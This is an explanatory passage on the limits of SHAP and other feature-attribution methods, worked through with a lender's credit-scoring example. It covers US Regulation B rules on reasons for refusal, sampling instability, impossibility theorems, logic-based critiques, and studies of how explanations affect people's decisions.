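US regulators faced this choice long before SHAP existed, because lenders that use credit scores have to select reasons for refusals. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on Regulation B, a lender may use either of two comparison groups. It may identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either approach.

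Both methods assume that each factor earns its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. The lender's score would work this way without its interaction term:

f = 20 + 10L + 15D + 5J

Higher scores are worse here, so the relevant amount is the applicant's points minus the group's average. The refused applicant now scores 50. All applicants average 5 points for income, 7.5 for debt and 2 for job history, and the refused applicant exceeds those averages by 5, 7.5 and 3. These differences are also the marginal SHAP values with the whole population as background data, because the commentary's method and marginal SHAP are the same calculation for a score that adds up points.

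Now suppose the lender accepts scores up to 40. The people who score exactly 40 have high debt and a short job history but not a low income. The refused applicant scores 10 points above their average for income and matches it for debt and job history. If the group also includes people who score 35, income still comes first, with 7.1 points against 4.3 for debt. The main reason for the refusal can therefore be debt or income, depending on which of the two permitted comparisons is used.

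The same thing happens with the original formula and its cutoff of 50. The accepted applicants closest to that cutoff score 40, and they again have high debt and a short job history. SHAP with this group as background gives income 30 points and the other features none. Yet removing high debt alone would lower the refused applicant's score to 35, well below the cutoff. Comparing an applicant with people who barely passed can hide a problem that those people share but offset in other ways.

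The commentary doesn't say which comparison group is better or how similar a new method's results must be. A lender using a model with interactions also has to decide what "the score for each factor" means, since the points for income depend on debt. SHAP provides one definition, but the commentary doesn't mention it. If a single factor, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, and no comparison group is needed.

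According to the commentary, a lender may calculate the comparison averages either while developing the scoring system or while using it. Averages from the development stage could describe applicants from several years earlier, when incomes and debts were different.

Two changes to Regulation B in 2026 left these comments intact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April, removed liability for policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. It revised parts of the commentary on those subjects but not the comments on selecting reasons. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A second rule, issued on 1 May, dealt with small-business lending data in a separate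 part of the regulation, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

### A different question or a noisy answer

Changing the reference data from all applicants to those near the cutoff changes the question being answered, while drawing a new sample from the same population changes only the estimate of the answer. Both can alter an explanation, but only the variation between samples is an error that more computing can reduce.

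The lender's population shows how large the sampling error can be. Compared with one randomly chosen person, the refused applicant's low income is worth 0, 20 or 30 points, with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 11.4. Averaging over 100 randomly chosen people divides the standard deviation by 10, so the estimate for income is typically off by about 1.1 points. The estimate for debt is typically off by about 1.4 points.

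Debt's true lead over income is only 2.5 points, so these small errors sometimes reverse the order. Income ranks first in about 4% of background samples of 100 people. If the lender ran the explanation twice with separate samples of that size, the main reason would differ between the two runs about 8% of the time. Income would rank first in 19% of samples of 25 people and in almost no samples of 1,000.

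More background rows bring the estimates closer to 11 and 13.5, not to 20 and 25, the answer for a reference person with no marks. Comparing the applicant with that one person involves no background sampling error, but it would be a poor estimate of how the applicant differs from the population.

Fixing the software's random seed makes every run draw the same rows, so the explanation can be reproduced, but this doesn't make it more accurate. If the sample happens to contain too many people with high debt, the error affects every explanation the lender produces with that sample.

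### How often the top feature changes

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters in practice. Their term "explanation multiplicity" means that the same method, applied to the same case, produces different explanations in different runs. They used four datasets:

- German Credit, with 988 loan applicants and 16 features
- Diabetes, with 392 patients and 8 features
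- ACS Income, with 45,960 people from a US census survey and 8 features
- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features

The researchers trained five types of model, from single decision trees to a neural network for tabular data called FT-Transformer. They kept each trained model fixed so that retraining could not affect the explanations, then explained every test case five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows. This gave ten pairs of explanations per case. They chose 100 rows because SHAP's own tutorials widely use that size.

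For FT-Transformer, KernelSHAP and randomly chosen backgrounds, they counted how often the most important feature differed.

| Dataset | Test cases | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The 42.9% comes from one model on one dataset, and the first two rows show that the top feature can be quite stable with the same number of background rows. But for a borrower in the third row, there was roughly a two-in-three chance that five runs would not all give the same main reason for the prediction.

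The attributions changed very little. Almost no pair of runs on Give Me Some Credit differed by more than the researchers' randomised benchmark, on a measure based on the distance between the two lists of attributions. The features' ranking still changed, probably because several had nearly equal attributions, as income and debt do for the refused applicant. Only 6.7% of these borrowers had serious payment problems. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions leave small gaps between ranks, but they did not establish that this caused the rankings to change.

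The explanation of a confident prediction can still change from run to run. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the amount requested, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. This was an extreme example, and for the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

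KernelSHAP's attributions can also vary because the method may sample subsets of features as well as background rows. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so the study's budget of 1,024 subsets covered every possible subset, and subset sampling can't explain the result there. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, which exceeds the budget, so its variation mixes both kinds of sampling error. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't attribute all the variation to the background rows.

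Larger backgrounds helped to separate the effect of sampling background rows from the effect of sampling feature subsets. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background rows and 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced disagreement to almost zero. On German Credit, the neural networks' top-three sets still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs with all 790 rows, because the software was still sampling feature subsets.

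Computing time limits how many background rows can be used. Explaining the 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases once, with only 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Each explanation combined 1,024 feature subsets with the 100 rows, so the model had to score 102,400 inputs. Using 16 times as many rows would require about 16 times as many inputs but would reduce random sampling error only to about a quarter of its original size.

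Choosing the rows more carefully gave mixed results. The "compress then explain" method selects rows whose overall distribution resembles that of the full training data. With this method, the top feature changed in 32.0% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, down from 42.9%, but the rate rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes, to 4.9% and 7.3%.

### Steadier answers from clustered data

In the study, k-means clustering produced the most stable backgrounds. It divides the training data into groups of similar cases and replaces each group with its centre, weighted by the group's size. The software rounds each value in a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data. Different runs find similar centres, so their explanations vary much less.

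For the lender's applicants, such an answer is stable but differs from the one for the full population. The best division into two groups has one centre with neither low income nor high debt and another with both, each representing half the applicants. Only 40% of each group have a short job history, so rounding gives both centres a long one. The refused applicant then gets 10 points for income, 12.5 for debt and 5 for job history, whereas the full population gives 11, 13.5 and 3. Job history gets too much credit because neither centre has a short one. Repeating the calculation with these centres gives exactly the same result, so it would not reveal the error.

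Hwang and colleagues checked for such differences by comparing sampled explanations with ones that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, random backgrounds gave a different set of top three features from the full data in 6% of comparisons, and k-means backgrounds did so in 89%. K-means defines a different background and therefore a different target, so Hwang and colleagues do not simply call this an error. A user who wants a comparison with the weighted k-means centres gets a steady answer, but agreement between k-means runs is no evidence of accuracy for a comparison with the whole population. Someone can also mislead an auditor by deliberately choosing unrepresentative background data, which can make a feature look unimportant without any change to the model.

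## What a reader may conclude from an attribution

An applicant who reads that low income added 11 points to their risk score will probably conclude that a higher income would lower it. That is true for this applicant, but it doesn't follow from the attribution, which measures how much income contributed to the current score, not how the score would change if income changed.

### Three inferences that can fail

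The simplest counterexample has only one feature. Let f(x) = 1 − |x|, where |x| is the size of x without its sign, and suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The output rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, and its average is 0.5. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be the whole gap between the output and the average, which is 0.5 − |x|.

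| x | Output | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +1 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The sign of an attribution does not show whether raising the feature would raise the output, though many readers assume it does. At x = 0.25 the attribution is positive, but raising x lowers the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs when x is between 0 and 0.5 or between −1 and −0.5, which is half the population, so guessing the direction from the attribution's sign is no better than chance.

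A feature can also matter when its attribution is zero. At x = 0.5 the attribution is zero because the output there equals the average, but x is the model's only feature, and raising it to 0.75 would halve the output.

The third inference, that the feature with the largest attribution is the one to change, can be wrong. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has an unpaid bill or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. If the attribution compares the applicant with someone who has neither, each gets half the credit for the refusal. Paying the bill wouldn't change the decision, because the judgment alone is enough for a refusal. In other cases the top feature is something the applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy. Attributions also don't measure how hard a feature is to change.

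### No rule for reading attributions works for every model

A cleverer way of reading the numbers might seem to solve this. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), prove that for a large family of methods no such rule works in general. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete.** The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the reference data.
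- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, the method explains each function separately, so a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour near the case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are rich enough, and ReLU networks can represent them.

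Suppose a reader uses a rule to judge from the attributions whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the case. The rule has one success rate for models whose output rises and another for models whose output falls. With random guessing, the two rates add up to 100%. For example, a reader who guesses "rises" 70% of the time, whatever the attributions, is right for 70% of the rising models and 30% of the falling ones. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a total above 100% across all the models in the class.

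The proof uses pairs of models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the case. With one feature, 1 − |x| and |x| are such a pair at x = 0.5. Both output 0.5 there, both average 0.5 and both give x an attribution of zero, but the first is falling and the second is rising. A rule based only on the attribution gives the same answer for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Knowing the output too wouldn't help, because it is also the same for both.

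Such pairs exist for other attributions too. You can start with any behaviour near the case, then raise or lower the function farther away until its average produces the attribution you want. Completeness guarantees that the attribution changes with the average. With several features, linearity lets you do this for each feature separately and add the resulting functions to get the complete model. This works only if some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about.

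The theorem is about how little a reader can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two properties, as SHAP does. Later summaries sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any rich enough class contains misleading models, but not how often training produces one. It doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. A marginal SHAP value in a linear model is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a reader who knows that difference can divide by it to recover the slope, unless it is zero. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, because that version can attribute one feature's effect to another.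 That doesn't make conditional SHAP safer for this purpose, since the two versions are identical when there is only one feature or the features are independent.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on two tasks: recourse, or finding a change that would improve the outcome for a particular person, and detecting spurious features, which affect the model's output although they should not. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did better but were also unreliable. A gradient gives the right slope for 1 − |x| at x = 0.5, but it describes only the effect of very small changes in x.

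Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. The refused applicant's question takes three runs. Without the low income the score is 40, without the high debt it is 35, and without the short job history it is 65. Either of the first two changes would be enough to bring the score below the cutoff of 50. Models with many features allow too many changes to try them all, but a random sample may be enough. If 5% of the permitted changes would lead to acceptance, 59 random tries have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The changes tried have to be ones that could really happen. Applicants can't run the lender's model, so the lender would have to do this for them.

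### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a reader learns about a model from a single explanation. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that give the known output for the case. The explanation then rules out some of these. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

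By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and gradients do if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small. The methods therefore have guarantees mainly for simple or smooth models, which are the ones people least need explained.

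An exactly calculated, non-zero marginal SHAP value proves that the model uses the feature, which may be just what an auditor wants to know. For everyday purposes, Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information at all. Under their definition, knowing that a model uses a feature counts for little, because the set of models that use it can be as complex as the full set. Their definition suits a reader who wants to predict what the model will do with other inputs.

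They also suggest that a developer could make explanations more informative by disclosing how smooth the model is, or by giving explanations for a whole region around the case. For 1 − |x|, the attribution at 0.5 is zero, which doesn't show whether the function is rising or falling, but the attributions at 0.45 and 0.55 are +0.05 and −0.05, which suggest a slope of −1. Plotting the attributions for the whole population would reproduce the function exactly, shifted down by 0.5. This works so well because the model has a single feature. When features interact, a feature's attribution also changes with the values of other features.

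Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current local methods being appropriate for that purpose without additional information.

### Counterexamples from logic

Another criticism compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They argue that a feature should get zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

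Their example has three yes-or-no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with all eight combinations equally likely. The output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0.

| Case (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output | Smallest sufficient sets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | x₁ and x₂ | −1/4, −3/8, +1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x₁ and x₂; x₂ and x₃ | 0, +3/8, +1/8 |

At (1, 0, 1), the switch points to x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant, but it gets an attribution of 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), the switch is relevant but gets an attribution of zero.

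Both results make sense as contributions. Before the switch's position is known, learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4, and the Shapley value averages over orders in which that happens. The switch's zero is also reasonable, since flipping it changes nothing when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Logical relevance concerns which features guarantee the output, while Shapley values divide the output's distance from an average among the features, and the two don't have to agree. The counterexamples are a problem for anyone who substitutes one for the other. Many people do, since SHAP is popular partly because of the idea that features without influence get zero.

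Tiny Boolean functions may be unrepresentative, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the same problems in decision trees and decision diagrams for public datasets. It also defends the definition of relevance on the grounds that researchers in logic have used it since the 1990s, but a well-established definition may still not capture what people want from an attribution.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss an example that is harder to dismiss, with two features and a numerical output. If x₁ is 1, the output is always 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the case (1, 1), changing x₁ raises the output to 1.5, while changing x₂ has no effect. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. All four combinations are equally likely, so the features are independent,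 and the marginal and conditional versions give the same values.

Comparing the case with each possible reference shows where the numbers come from.

| Reference case | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.5 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.25** |

The zero for x₁ is the average of two opposite contributions. The reference (0, 1), which differs from the case only in x₁, gives the answer most people would expect, but averaging over the population hides that answer. A reader who sees a zero can't tell whether the feature had no effect or had opposite effects in different comparisons that cancelled out.

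The critics have changed their view of the remedy. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought that changing the value function was unlikely to produce Shapley values that both respected relevance and were fast to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) began to look for modified scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to existing definitions of SHAP rather than to Shapley values themselves, but still advises against using current SHAP software where rigour is essential. Létoffé and colleagues base their corrected scores on logical sufficiency. A simple value function of this kind gives a group of features 1 if fixing them guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

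That matches intuition, but it loses much of what makes SHAP useful to the lender. The numbers no longer split a gap in the score among the features, so the lender can't use them to say that debt accounts for 13.5 points of it. A guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, including unrealistic ones.

Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the feature rankings from the public SHAP software with those from exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases from six datasets. The software put every pair of features in the right order in only 113 cases (3.5%). Some of the errors may just swap features with nearly equal values, because counting wrongly ordered pairs doesn't show how close the values were.

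### When methods disagree about one case

Readers often see only one explanation, but another method might have given a quite different one. Consider an applicant with a low income, no high debt and a long job history, who scores 30.

| Method | Low income | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| SHAP, compared with a person with no marks | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP, compared with all applicants | 6 | −16.5 | −2 |

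The number for debt is positive, zero or negative depending on the method, and all three are correct. It is positive when the method measures the effect of taking on high debt, which would add 35 points to this person's score. It is zero when the method compares this person with someone who has no marks, because neither has high debt. It is negative when the method compares the score with the average, because not having high debt keeps this person's score well below it.

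According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods across four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Such disagreement is an error only where it comes from noise in a method. It also arises because some methods measure sensitivity and others contribution, and because some use different references.

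Even Shapley methods can disagree with one another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found clusters among the versions that draw missing values from the data. The marginal version agreed well with one that draws each missing feature separately, but a reference of all zeros gave rankings unlike those of either.

A reader can't resolve a disagreement between methods by choosing the answer most of them share. For the refused applicant, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP all rank debt first. Their agreement is reassuring about the formula but is not evidence about who will repay a loan. Agreement on one model is also weak evidence about the next one, since Caraker and colleagues proved that a ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some pairs unranked.

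### Effects on people's decisions

Even an attribution with a narrow meaning could help people make decisions. In one of the more realistic tests, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no Shapley version reliably improved accuracy, although only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. Participants saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They then judged whether each case was risky and rated their own confidence and the explanation's clarity.

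Compared with no explanation, the odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher, and chance could account for all of these differences. The explanations did not make decisions reliably faster either. The conditional version clearly raised confidence, and so did the versions that use counterfactual cases or the average person as references, which raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 55% and 49%. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to question the model when it is wrong. The study couldn't observe whether people learn to discount the explanations over months of use.

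Participants' ratings of clarity had little to do with theoretical merit. They rated the version that draws each missing feature separately as clearest, although it ignores every correlation and so creates many unrealistic inputs. Standard technical tests didn't predict the ratings either. Explanations concentrated on a few features went with lower confidence in this study, although researchers often assume that people prefer them.

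Putting an explanation into words does not seem to make people's decisions more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model, in a study with 6,400 decisions about census and student data. Accuracy did not differ detectably between people who saw only the prediction and those who also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants didn't find them convincing.

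Following a model more often is harmful only when the person would have done better alone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes how hard it was to design a task where this could happen. The researchers asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In an earlier laboratory study, people had been right just under 70% of the time, while simple models exceeded 95%. With a gap that large, people do best to accept the model's answer and ignore the explanation. The researchers therefore limited the model's training until it was about as accurate as people, and showed SHAP explanations of its predictions. Results from an evenly matched task like this one may not apply where the model is much better or much worse than its users.

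Older studies suggest something similar. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites evidence that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that data scientists rely too heavily on tools such as SHAP. Explanations could also make human auditors faster, and one kind helped people influence a model in an experiment by Arora and colleagues. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident about whether the reviews were positive or negative. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave them no additional help, but they did significantly better when shown the coefficients of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model. These coefficients describe the language model's behaviour across all reviews.

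One possible reason is that the participants needed to predict how the model would react to new text, and a local attribution describes only the text it was computed for. Attributions have most clearly succeeded when developers used them to look for faults, as when researchers used SHAP to find an error in a hospital's electronic records. A developer can investigate a strange attribution, but someone deciding a single case usually has no time or means to do so.

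### What to report with an attribution

Readers can interpret an attribution only if they know how someone calculated it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report local attributions, based on the view that no method is free of assumptions. They organise those assumptions into five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be missing
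- the reference, which defines what the case is compared with
- the path from the reference to the case, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
- the distribution of altered copies, for methods such as LIME
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network and need to keep some total constant at each layer

No method uses all five. For SHAP, the value function and the reference matter most, and "we used SHAP" specifies neither.

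A report also needs to state which output the attributions divide. Suppose the lender explains the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The lender refuses 40% of applicants, so the refused applicant's output is 60 percentage points above average. Marginal SHAP gives 30 points each to income and debt, and nothing to job history. With a cutoff of 50, job history never decides whether this lender refuses anyone, although it contributes 3 points to the applicant's score. Listing job history as a reason for the refusal would be misleading, but the attributions for the score don't show that.

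The report should also list the model version, the features and any grouping of them, and the software's version and settings. If the software used sampling, the report should give the number of background rows and feature subsets and show how much the values change when the software draws new ones, because the ranking may depend on the particular sample.

The model gave the refused applicant a risk score of 70, compared with an average of 42.5 for all applicants. Marginal SHAP, calculated exactly for the three features in the formula, assigns 13.5 points of the difference to high debt, 11 to low income and 3 to short job history. These points do not show how far the score would fall if the applicant's circumstances changed. To explain that, the lender can also report the results of running the model again with one entry changed. The score is 35 without the high debt and 40 without the low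 income, both below the cutoff of 50.
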